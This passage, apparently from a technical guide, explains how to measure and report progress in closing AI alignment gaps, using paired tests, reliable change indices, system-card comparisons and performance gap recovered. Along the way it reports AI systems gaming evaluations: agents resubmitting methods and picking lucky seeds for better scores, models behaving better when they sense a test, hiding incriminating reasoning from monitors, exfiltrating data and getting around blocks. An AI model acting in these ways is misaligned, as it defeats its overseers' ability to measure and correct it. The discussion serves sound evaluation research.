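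One possible explanation is that the model's own responses made a poor baseline in this experiment. The model had no instruction training, so its responses may have been little guide to how it would behave after learning to hold a conversation. If so, subtracting them mostly added noise. The subtraction also takes longer, because the model has to write a response to every prompt. Scoring 1,000 examples took Kowal and colleagues 142 seconds with the difference and 57 seconds without it.

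### Checks before trusting a top-ranked subset

A developer can first rescore the selected pairs with new prompt wordings and a second reward model, preferably one with a different base model. If the selected gaps averaged 2 points above the dataset's mean the first time and 1.2 points the second time, and both sets of gaps have the same spread, the ratio of 0.6 estimates the reliability. Selecting pairs by their measured gaps would then yield about 77 percent of the gain in true gaps that selecting by the true gaps would. If the gaps of the most extreme pairs fall much further than this ratio predicts, the first reward model probably made large mistakes on those pairs.

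Both reward models could share a mistake, so someone should also read the extreme cases. If 100 pairs from the top of the ranking are mixed with 100 random ones, and the labels and scores are hidden, the reader can't just agree with the ranking. If the reader then disagrees with 20 of the top labels and 5 of the random ones, wrong labels are probably more common at the top. Even if the reader finds no errors in 100 pairs, the error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 percent.

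The most informative check is to compare a model trained on the selected subset with models trained on equally large subsets chosen at random, by the target alone, and by the current estimate alone. Each comparison needs several seeds, with a new random subset for every random run. For example, if the final benchmark score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1.2 points with three runs per method. The developer would need about nine runs per method for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true advantage of 2 points. The benchmarks should include skills whose examples the ranking might have filtered out, such as the mathematical skill that Mistral lost when it was trained on only the easiest half of the data.

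## Judging whether a newer model has narrowed the gap

After training a new version of the model on the selected pairs, the developer wants to know whether it is closer to the target than the old version. This progress is often easier to measure than the size of the remaining gap, because both versions are compared with the same target.

### When the target cancels

As in the earlier example of harmful-answer rates, subtracting the new version's gap from the old one's removes the target:

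progress = (target − old estimate) − (target − new estimate) = new estimate − old estimate

Suppose a developer thinks an ideally honest model would score 90 on a test. The old version scores 60 and the new one 70, so the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 20. If the right target is 85, both gaps are 5 points too large, but the gap has still shrunk by 10 points. Errors in the targets also cancel when each prompt has its own target, provided the developer uses the same stored targets for both versions.

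Taking absolute values can stop the error in the target from canceling. Suppose the target margin for a preference pair is estimated at 5, and the model's margin rises from 3 to 6. M1, the absolute difference, falls from 2 to 1, which is progress of 1. If the true target is 7, M1 should fall from 4 to 1, which is progress of 3.

Rescaling can hide progress. Alignment potential divides each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset. If training doubled every implicit margin and the developer recalculated the standard deviation for the new version, the rescaled margins would be the same as before. The developer should use the old version's standard deviation for both versions.

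If the target changes between versions, the progress includes that change:

progress = (new estimate − old estimate) − (new target − old target)

For example, a model's margin might rise from 1 to 1.6 while a retrained reward model raises the target from 3 to 3.5. The gap shrinks by only 0.1, although the model's margin has grown by 0.6. Using two targets also adds the random error of each to the measured change in the gap. If the standard error is 0.3 for each current estimate and 0.4 for each target, the change in the gap has a standard error of 0.42 with a shared target and 0.71 with separate targets.

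Changing the judge has a similar effect. If a new judge grades 3 points more generously, the new version seems to have gained 3 points. A developer who has saved the old version's answers can have the new judge grade both versions and compare those scores.

If a test changes, the old model has to be run again on the new version before a newer model can be compared with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test of whether a model tries to get around a block that a second model has placed on an action. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5 percent of runs. After OpenAI slightly updated the test later in September, the same model tried in 7.3 percent. If a newer model had then scored 5 percent on the updated test, it would have shown no improvement over the old figure but a 2.3-point improvement over the new one. Part of the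 rise could also be variation between runs, which the card doesn't separate from the effect of the update. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its current scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

### Scoring both versions on the same items

To find the standard error of an average change, a developer subtracts the old score from the new one on every item and calculates the standard deviation of these differences:

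standard error of the average change = standard deviation of the item changes / √(number of items)

Testing both versions on the same prompts works better than testing each on different prompts because some prompts are hard for both. Subtracting one version's score from the other's on each prompt removes this shared difficulty.

Suppose both versions answer the same 400 prompts. The old version fails on 48 (12 percent) and the new one on 32 (8 percent).

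| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 348 | 4 |
| Old version fails | 20 | 28 |

The new version fixed 20 failures and introduced 4. The item changes have a standard deviation of 0.24, so the 4-point improvement has a standard error of 1.2 points. If the same failure rates had come from two separate sets of 400 prompts, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and the improvement could easily be luck. With separate sets, matching the precision of the paired test would take about 1,200 prompts per version. Pairing helps here because the versions share 28 failures, and it would not have helped if they had failed on entirely different prompts.

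Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers publish these paired differences and their standard errors. Averaging several answers to each question can reduce the error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) considers a 164-question test on which a model gets half the answers right. With pairing alone, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 4 points, so only differences of about 8 points or more are statistically significant. Averaging repeated answers as well reduces the standard error to 1 or 2 points. This is especially useful on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where randomness in the models' answers usually caused more than twice as much error as the choice of questions.

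The calculation changes if the items are not independent. Suppose the 400 prompts are 100 questions in four wordings each, and changes on wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error rises from 1.2 to 1.9 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions instead of individual wordings. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

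Developers often compare more than two versions. Six models make 15 pairs, and if the models were all equally good, testing every pair at the 5 percent level would still produce an average of 0.75 false positives. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

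### The reliable change index

The average change can be precise even when the changes on single items have low reliability, so a developer who wants to know which items improved needs a separate test. The reliable change index divides the change in an item's score by the standard error of the difference. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the errors are normally distributed, an item that has not changed will fall outside these limits 5 percent of the time.

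Clinical psychologists use the index to decide whether a patient has really improved. Maassen's *The Reliability-Weighted Measure of Individual Change as an Indicator of Reliable Change* traces its history. Three psychotherapy researchers proposed a version in 1984 that had the wrong standard error. Two other researchers corrected it in 1986, unaware that their procedure was already in a 1962 statistics textbook.

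A later version replaced the observed change with an estimate shrunk toward the group's average, which can give absurd results. Suppose the reliability of the changes is 0.4 and the average change is an improvement of 6 standard errors. An item that got worse by 2.5 standard errors would have an estimated change of 0.4 × (−2.5) + 0.6 × 6 = +2.6, and would count as reliably improved. Maassen recommends the original version, which uses the observed change.

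A control group can show whether the index's actual error rate matches the expected one. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people offered support to a chatbot that described a personal or workplace trouble, and a language model judge scored their empathy. Among people who got no coaching, 4.5 percent crossed the threshold in either direction, close to the expected 5 percent. With feedback from an AI coach, 21.6 percent reliably improved. For language models, scoring the old version twice serves as the control. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a test, comparing two samples from the same model.

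### Opposite changes behind a small gain

Cacioli applied the index to the same 2,000 questions used for the reliabilities given earlier. They come from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, and are split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times, at temperature 0.7 so that its answers could vary, and its score on a question is the share it got right. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It measured accuracy, not alignment, so the results show how a benchmark average can behave but not whether these models became safer.

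Many items couldn't show a change because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong. Cacioli excluded these and classified the rest.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 2,000 items | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Items excluded | 1,048 | 1,348 |
| Items remaining | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 33.7% | 46.9% |
| No reliable change | 37.9% | 14.1% |
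| Reliably deteriorated | 28.4% | 39.0% |

The net gains of 1.6 and 2.8 points were small because large movements in opposite directions nearly canceled. The estimates of these gains are fairly precise. Llama's gain has a standard error of about 0.2 points if it describes only these 2,000 questions. If the questions are treated as a sample from a larger population, the standard error is at least 0.5 points, because the model's changes varied so much between questions.

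The changes also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse on more physics items than it improved on, and Qwen 3 did the same in law. Each model gained in its other three subjects. Someone who upgraded to Llama 3.1 for physics work because of its higher average would have got a model that was worse at physics.

The exact number of reliable changes is doubtful, for several reasons. The percentages for Llama's 952 remaining items imply 591 reliable changes, but the paper also reports 426 for the full benchmark, which should be the same number. (For Qwen, both counts are 560.)

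The threshold is also too low for items of middling difficulty. Cacioli used the same standard error for every item in a pair, an average lowered by the many items with no variation. For Llama, any change of 0.2 or more counted as reliable. But if both versions have a 50 percent chance of answering an item correctly, their scores over ten answers will differ by at least 0.2 about half the time. Cacioli considers the single threshold conservative because thresholds set separately by difficulty found even more changes. It may be conservative for the total number of changes, but it still produces false alarms on items of middling difficulty.

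Cacioli also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the version labels to see how many changes would appear by chance. Llama's 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations both exceeded the threshold of 229. Qwen's 306 improvements narrowly exceeded its threshold of 299, but its 254 deteriorations were below it.

These thresholds are almost exactly those you would get by randomly swapping all ten of an item's answers between the versions. A swap turns an improvement into an equally large deterioration, so the total number of changed items stays the same. With 560 changed items, there would be 280 improvements on average, and more than about 299 only 5 percent of the time. Such a test can detect an imbalance between improvements and deteriorations, but not whether more items changed than random answers would explain. Llama's threshold matches a total of 426 changes, not 591. With the smaller total,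 Llama had about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, and neither number would exceed the threshold.

The size of the changes is better evidence that many were real. By chance, at most about 12 percent of items would change by 0.4 or more, but about 32 percent of Llama's remaining items and 72 percent of Qwen's changed by that much.

Regression toward the mean explains part of the pattern. Among Llama's remaining items with an initial score of 0.2 or less, 163 reliably improved and none deteriorated. Among those that started at 0.8 or more, 105 deteriorated and none improved. An item that starts at zero can't deteriorate, and the exclusion rule exaggerated this effect by removing the items that stayed at zero. Cacioli argues that regression can't explain why one model family declined in physics and the other in law, since it should affect every subject alike.

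For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the index with the usual method of asking each question once at temperature 0. This method missed 179 of the 425 items that had reliably changed, or 42 percent. It flagged 329 items as changed, but 83 of them, or 25 percent, had no reliable change. Those 83 are about 5 percent of the roughly 1,570 unchanged items, not 25 percent as the paper's abstract says. Both error rates are calculated by treating the index as correct, so any mistakes in the index affect them too.

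### How many answers a change score needs

Cacioli concludes that three answers per item are enough for a reliability of 0.90, but that applies to one version's scores. Changes between versions are less reliable. The next table applies the formula for the reliability of a difference to the reliabilities and spreads of the two Llama versions' scores.

| Correlation between the versions' ten-answer scores | Reliability of item changes, ten answers | Reliability of item changes, one answer |
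|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

With a correlation of 0.80, three answers per item would give the changes a reliability of about 0.63. The average size of Llama's item changes implies that the correlation was at most about 0.81, so the first row is about right or slightly understates the reliability. The second row is closer to a comparison of two checkpoints from the same training run, which answer most items alike. A developer comparing such checkpoints would need many more than ten answers per item to tell which items had improved, even though each version's scores are very reliable.

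### Ranking gaps close to the target

Successful training makes gaps harder to rank even when the target is fixed. Suppose a developer measures a model's failure rate in 50 categories of request, with a target of zero and a standard error of 0.05 for each rate. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 across categories, the reliability of the gaps is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.80. Suppose training then lowers most of the true rates and the standard deviation across categories shrinks to 0.03. With the same standard error, the reliability falls to 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.0025), or 0.26. The category with the largest measured gap may now rank first only because of measurement error.

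The standard error of a failure rate also shrinks as the rate nears zero, but usually not fast enough to keep reliability from falling. With 64 prompts per category and an average failure rate of 20 percent, the standard error is about 0.05. If every category's rate fell to a tenth of its old value, the standard error would drop to about 0.017. But the standard deviation of the true rates would drop proportionally more, from 0.10 to 0.01, so reliability would fall from about 0.80 to 0.25.

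More testing can restore the ranking, but when the standard deviation is 0.03 and the standard error is 0.05, getting back to a reliability of 0.80 takes about 11 times as many prompts per category.

### When no failures appear

A model that never fails a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np) for small p. This chance is 5 percent when np is about 3, so zero failures in n trials are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The ordinary standard error is useless here because its formula gives zero when there are no failures.

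*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public safety tests. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a true harmful-answer rate as high as 0.57 percent, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would have a 73 percent chance of passing StrongREJECT, a 313-prompt test, without a failure. Reducing that chance below 5 percent would take almost 3,000 prompts. The rule assumes independent trials, so 520 rewordings of a few requests would provide much weaker evidence.

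Rare failures also make it hard to show progress. If the old version failed twice in 1,000 trials and the new one never failed in the same number, the new one might be no safer. If their failure rates were equal, there would be a 1 in 4 chance that both failures came from the old version. When the new version has no failures in the same number of trials, the old one needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual two-sided 5 percent level.

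### Comparisons in system cards

The largest comparison in OpenAI's card used 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and sampled a new final turn from both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A monitoring model graded the severity of any misaligned behavior in these turns. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at this level or above and GPT-6 Astra received 34, a drop of 53 percent.

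The text gives no margin of error for this drop. If flags occur independently, the counts imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 30 to 69 percent, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence of a drop is weaker for a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol. It received 42 flags on 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a drop of 36 percent with an interval from about 6 to 57 percent.

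These intervals don't account for mistakes by the monitor, which judged misalignment from the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before acting. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the monitor had caught 80 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe actions but only 50 percent of Astra's, the real numbers would be about 91 and 68, and the drop would be a quarter instead of half.

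A smaller total can also hide increases, as in Cacioli's accuracy data. Astra received fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials. GPT-6 Sol received more flags for exfiltration (sending data where it should not go).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It reports that in an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was a "slight regression" compared with Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior, but better than Mythos 5. The executive summary doesn't give the size or error of either difference, although it describes a small drop in a factual accuracy score as within error bars. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints.

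*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of outside notes on an earlier Anthropic model, describes 2,300 sessions built from about 1,150 scenarios, with a judge model scoring about 30 kinds of behavior. Sessions from the same scenario are not independent, which affects the standard error. If two models behaved identically, one or two of the 30 scores would probably still differ significantly at the 5 percent level.

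The table compares how some of these results were reported. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the data-labeling test, in which a model could falsify labels in a simulated study of AI welfare.

| Comparison | Older model | Newer model | Error reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flags on coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 of 54,218 | 34 of 54,218 | Counts, but no interval in the text |
| Cyber jailbreaks refused (OpenAI) | 59.0% | 91.5% | 95 percent intervals |
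| Misaligned outcomes in workplace tasks (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% | None beside the rates |
| Runs with falsified labels (Apollo, in OpenAI's card) | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 | Counts, but no interval in the text |
| Overall misaligned behavior (Anthropic) | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1, slightly worse | None in the summary |

None of these entries includes a second scoring of the older model under the same conditions, which would show how much its rate varies when nothing has changed. This hardly matters for the largest differences, because sampling error can't explain a difference between 0.17 percent and 36 percent. It matters more for the "slight regression" and for GPT-6 Sol's flags.

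The jailbreak comparison favors the newer model in a way that its intervals don't reflect. Attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the older model's low score partly reflects how OpenAI chose the test. OpenAI says it expects low scores from the older models for this reason. This is another case of the regression effect, because a new model with different weaknesses would do better on these prompts even if it were just as easy to attack with new ones. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training data, which tests whether Astra merely learned to resist one attacker. A fairer test of progress would have the same attackers spend equal effort on each model.

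How much a newer model improves also depends on the test conditions. In the workplace test, the rate of misaligned outcomes fell by 15.4 percentage points when the models had no policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. With such a policy, which is the default for users, the rate fell by 5 points, from 8.0 to 3.0 percent.

### Models that behave differently in tests

A model that recognizes a test and behaves better because of it has a biased score. Running more trials gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests, which may not be how it behaves in use. Newer models often recognize tests more readily, so the bias may not cancel when one version's score is subtracted from another's. It would cancel, as a shared target does, if both versions reacted to tests in the same way.

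Suppose two versions of a model both misbehave in 20 percent of real tasks, but being tested lowers the old version's rate by 2 percentage points and the new version's by 12. The measured rates are then 18 and 8 percent, so the gap seems to have narrowed by 10 points even though behavior in real use hasn't changed. Running 100,000 trials would make the standard error very small but wouldn't correct this bias.

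peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure this effect in one environment where Anthropic's models tend to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The newer model therefore looks 23 points better without the line and 46 points better with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and a single environment can't show how large the effect is elsewhere. It does show that the bias can differ sharply between consecutive versions.

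Developers more often measure how frequently a model seems to notice a test than how much this changes its behavior. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and found that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

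In OpenAI's coding comparison, Astra's chain of thought mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To account for this, OpenAI looked at only the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags. Stated awareness therefore probably doesn't explain the drop, but the filter misses cases where a model notices a test without writing it down. In Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

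A developer can measure the bias by running both models on the same tasks with and without signs that they are being tested. If the signs lower the old model's failure rate by 4 percentage points and the new model's by 10, then 6 points of any improvement measured with the signs come from the new model's stronger reaction to them. Removing every sign is difficult, so even a test designed without them may understate how often the new model misbehaves in use.

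## Reporting the share of a gap that has been closed

If the target is zero severe flags, the 53 percent drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is the share of the gap that the newer model closed. In general,

share closed = (new estimate − starting estimate) / (target − starting estimate)

A share of 0 means no progress, and a share of 1 means the model has reached the target. Researchers like this form because it puts tests with different amounts of room for improvement on one scale.

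Physics teachers used the same calculation long before AI researchers did. In a 1998 survey of physics courses, Richard Hake divided each class's average gain by the largest gain it could have made, and called the result the average normalized gain. In his example in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, a class's average score rises from 44 to 63 percent, which is 19 of a possible 56 points, or a normalized gain of 0.34.

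### Performance gap recovered

The best-known version in alignment research comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI models more capable than themselves, so they let a small, weak model stand in for the people. The weak model labels a set of examples, and a larger model trains on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they train another copy of the larger model on correct labels and call its score the strong ceiling. Then

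performance gap recovered (PGR) = (trained model − weak model) / (strong ceiling − weak model)

The starting estimate here is the weak model's score, not an earlier score of the model being trained. The target is also an estimate, because it comes from a training run and a finite test.

The median PGR on 22 language tasks was about 25 percent with the smallest weak model and the largest student. It rose to nearly 80 percent when Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers. On reward modeling, the task closest to alignment, ordinary training usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

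Later papers kept the formula, sometimes under other names. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) applies it to errors instead of accuracies, with the signs reversed. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) calls it "headroom closed" and uses a perfect score as the target, to compare skills that start at different levels. It also adds a control skill with a similarly low starting score, because a skill that starts low might improve more anyway.

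*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also measures the share of the gap to a perfect score that has been closed. In this study, AI agents searched for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy.

### Why the share is less stable than the scores

Suppose a weak model scores 60, the trained model 66 and the ceiling 70. The PGR is 6/10, or 0.60. Each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, roughly what a test of 1,000 questions gives at these accuracies. If R is the share and s is the standard error of each score, then

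standard error of the share ≈ (s / starting gap) × √[1 + (1 − R)² + R²]

Under the square root, the 1 comes from the trained model's score, (1 − R)² from the weak model's score, and R² from the ceiling. The result is about 0.18.

Now suppose the ceiling is only 63 and the trained model scores 61.8. The share is again 0.60, but its standard error is about 0.62. The standard errors of the two differences are still 2.1 points, but the starting gap is now 3 points instead of 10, so an error of the same size changes the share more than three times as much. The 95 percent interval for the starting gap runs from −1.2 to 7.2 points, so there may be no gap to close.

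An error in the weak model's score changes both the numerator and the denominator. If that score were 2 points too high by chance, the first example would give 4/8, or 0.50, instead of 0.60. The second would give −0.2/1, or −0.20, a larger error that comes mainly from the small gap. For shares between 0 and 1, the changes to the numerator and denominator partly cancel, so measuring the weak model separately for each would increase the standard error.

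Testing all three models on the same questions helps reduce the standard error. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the standard error in the first example falls from 0.18 to 0.13. Reducing the standard error in the second example to 0.18 only by adding questions would take about 11 times as many.

A fixed target also makes the share more precise. If the two class averages in Hake's example each had a standard error of 1.5 points, the normalized gain would have a standard error of only 0.03, mostly because the 56-point gap is so large.

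### Fieller's interval

The formula above is an approximation that fails when the starting gap is small. Fieller's interval avoids the division by testing each possible share and including every one that passes. If the true share were 0.9, the gain minus 0.9 times the starting gap would be zero, apart from error. In the first example this quantity is 6 − 9 = −3, with a standard error of 2.0. It is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so the 95 percent interval includes 0.9. A share of 1.1 gives −5 with a standard error of 2.2, which is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the interval excludes 1.1.

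In the second example, even a share of 50 passes the test. It gives 1.8 − 150 = −148.2, but the standard error grows to 105 because the calculation also multiplies the error in the gap by 50. Every other number, positive or negative, passes too. For very large shares, the test is effectively a test of whether the starting gap differs from zero, and here the gap is only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

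The table gives both kinds of 95 percent interval for a share of 0.60, with a standard error of 1.5 points on each score.

| Starting gap | 95% interval for the gap | Share ± 1.96 standard errors | Fieller's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.8 to 24.2 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.42 to 0.79 |
| 10 | 5.8 to 14.2 | 0.24 to 0.96 | 0.22 to 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.8 to 9.2 | −0.12 to 1.32 | −0.50 to 2.15 |
| 3 | −1.2 to 7.2 | −0.61 to 1.81 | Unbounded |

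*Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, explains that an unbounded interval is unavoidable, not a defect of the method. If the data allow a denominator arbitrarily close to zero, they also allow an arbitrarily large ratio. Any method that always gives finite limits, such as adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, can fall short of its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount.

Researchers can get finite limits by assuming that the true gap has some minimum size, but smaller minimums require larger samples. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) derives a guarantee in which halving the assumed minimum roughly quadruples the required sample.

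### Shares above 1 and below 0

In practice, PGR often falls outside the range from 0 to 1, although *Discrepancies are Virtue* says it usually lies within it. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from weaker reward models and measured how often the trained models picked the preferred response. The table shows four results for their method, ANCHOR, which keeps the trained model's internal representations close to those it had before training.

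| Model family and dataset | Weak | Trained | Ceiling | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 77.60 | 79.34 | 3.57 | 67% |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 69.47 | 72.86 | 72.64 | 3.39 | 107% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 76.07 | 79.23 | 0.33 | 9% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 73.80 | 71.31 | 2.75 | 1,058% |

The largest PGR comes from a smaller gain than either Llama result. Its starting gap is 0.26 points, with a standard error of about 0.56 judging by the variation between the three training seeds. On the same data, a rival method lost 3.42 points and got a PGR of −1,315 percent. Another rival method reached 1,537.5 percent on a safety dataset where the starting gap was 0.08 points, equivalent to about one of the 1,222 test pairs. Le and colleagues warn that small gaps produce such values and say they include PGR only for comparison with earlier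 work.

If random error puts the ceiling below the weak model's score, the sign of the share reverses. With a weak score of 60 and a ceiling of 59, a trained model that scores 62 gets a share of −2, while one that scores 57 gets +3.

A share above 1 can be real, because the strong ceiling is the score from one way of training on correct labels, and another way may do better. But small differences between scores can also produce a share above 1. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a PGR of 126.83 percent for a DeepSeek model on 500 mathematics problems. The weak model solved 11.4 percent of them, the ceiling model 19.6 percent and the trained model 21.8 percent, so the trained model solved 11 more problems than the ceiling model. If the three scores are treated as independent, Fieller's interval for the PGR runs from about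 72 to 255 percent, so these results do not show that the model passed its ceiling. The second stage of the paper's method raised PGR by 7.32 percentage points, which corresponds to three more problems solved.

The ceiling can also change. If extra training raises the trained model from 66 to 67 and the ceiling from 70 to 74, while the weak model stays at 60, PGR falls from 0.60 to 0.50 even though the trained model has improved. When Burns and colleagues added a training step that helped both the trained model and the ceiling model, they recalculated the ceiling, and PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Keeping the old ceiling would have overstated how much better the model was learning from weak labels.

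### Averaging over several tasks

Researchers with several tasks can average the shares closed on each task, or they can divide the average gain by the average starting gap. Physics teachers face the same choice with students' scores. Suppose one student falls from 90 to 80 percent and another rises from 10 to 20. The class average stays at 50, so the class's normalized gain is 0. But the students' own normalized gains are −1 and 0.11, which average −0.44. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) notes that Hake's official definition uses class averages, that many researchers average the students' normalized gains instead, and that the choice can matter for small classes.

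*A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) describes further problems with individual normalized gains. They have a maximum of 1 but no minimum, and a student who gets a perfect score on the first test and a lower score on the second has a gain of minus infinity. The paper also cites a study that found men learned more than women only when it used the normalized measure, so dividing by the room for improvement can change the conclusion about which group learned more.

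Le and colleagues' results show how large the difference can be for AI models. Across the 12 settings where they tested ANCHOR on the kind of data it was trained on, the average PGR is about 400 percent, while the average gain divided by the average starting gap is slightly over 100 percent. About four-fifths of the 400 percent comes from two settings with gaps of 0.26 and 0.08 points. The second calculation weights each task in proportion to its starting gap, so tasks with almost no gap have almost no influence. This weighting makes sense only if a point means about the same on every task.

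Burns and colleagues took the median over tasks, which also limits the influence of extreme values. For ANCHOR, the median is about 120 percent. But a median doesn't make the individual shares more precise, and if most tasks have tiny gaps, the median will be noisy too.

Chen and colleagues wanted methods that improve every benchmark, so they used the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root. If any benchmark shows no improvement, the overall score is zero. Shares of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.02 have a geometric mean of 0.17, but if random error turns the 0.02 into −0.02, the score drops to zero.

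### Picking the best share

Researchers often report the best result of many attempts. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents look for better ways to train on weak labels. Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. The post shows standard errors for the hand-tuned methods, but its text gives no raw accuracies or interval for the 0.97. The remaining 3 percent of the gap would be 0.6 points if the starting gap were 20 points, and less than 0.1 points if it were 3.

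When methods compete to close the same gap, they share one weak score and one ceiling, so errors in those scores can't change which method comes first. Repeated testing can change the ranking, though. Wen and colleagues let their agents submit predictions as often as they liked, and in an extreme case an agent kept picking the random seed that happened to score best and training the next model from it. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to a production model, the model's score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

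Chen and colleagues point out the same bias in their own results, where the winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard errors too high. In most of the cheating they caught, agents exploited this bias by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

The regression effect can also bias the starting score, because for each alignment failure Chen and colleagues chose the model with the most room to improve. If a model with a true score of 0.60 scored 0.55 on the test used to select it, it would seem to have closed 11 percent of the gap on a retest without any training.

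### What to report

Readers need the three raw scores first, each with its standard error, because they can calculate the share from the scores but can't recover the scores from the share alone. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues report that the method closed 60 percent of the gap, and they also give the average accuracies of 72, 78 and 82 percent, so readers can see that the gap was 10 points and the gain was 6.

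The starting gap and its interval come next. If that interval includes zero, the developer should leave out the share and report the gain in points. In the second worked example, the gain would be 1.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.4 to 6.0.

If the gap is clearly above zero, the developer can report the share closed after it, with Fieller's interval and a note on how they averaged over tasks. The gap's interval should at least exclude zero, but the share can still be very uncertain when it does. The 5-point gap in the earlier table meets this minimum, yet the interval for its share runs from −0.50 to 2.15. Even for the 10-point gap, which is nearly five standard errors above zero, the interval runs from 0.22 to 1.02.

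Developers can avoid many of these cases by checking the gap before training. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 and the test had at least 25 items. The upper limit ensures some measured room for improvement, but 25 items are too few to measure the gap precisely. A model that passes 22 of 25 items has a measured gap of 0.12, but its true gap could be from about 0.03 to 0.31. With 200 items, close to the average in their benchmarks, the same pass rate narrows the range to about 0.08 to 0.17.
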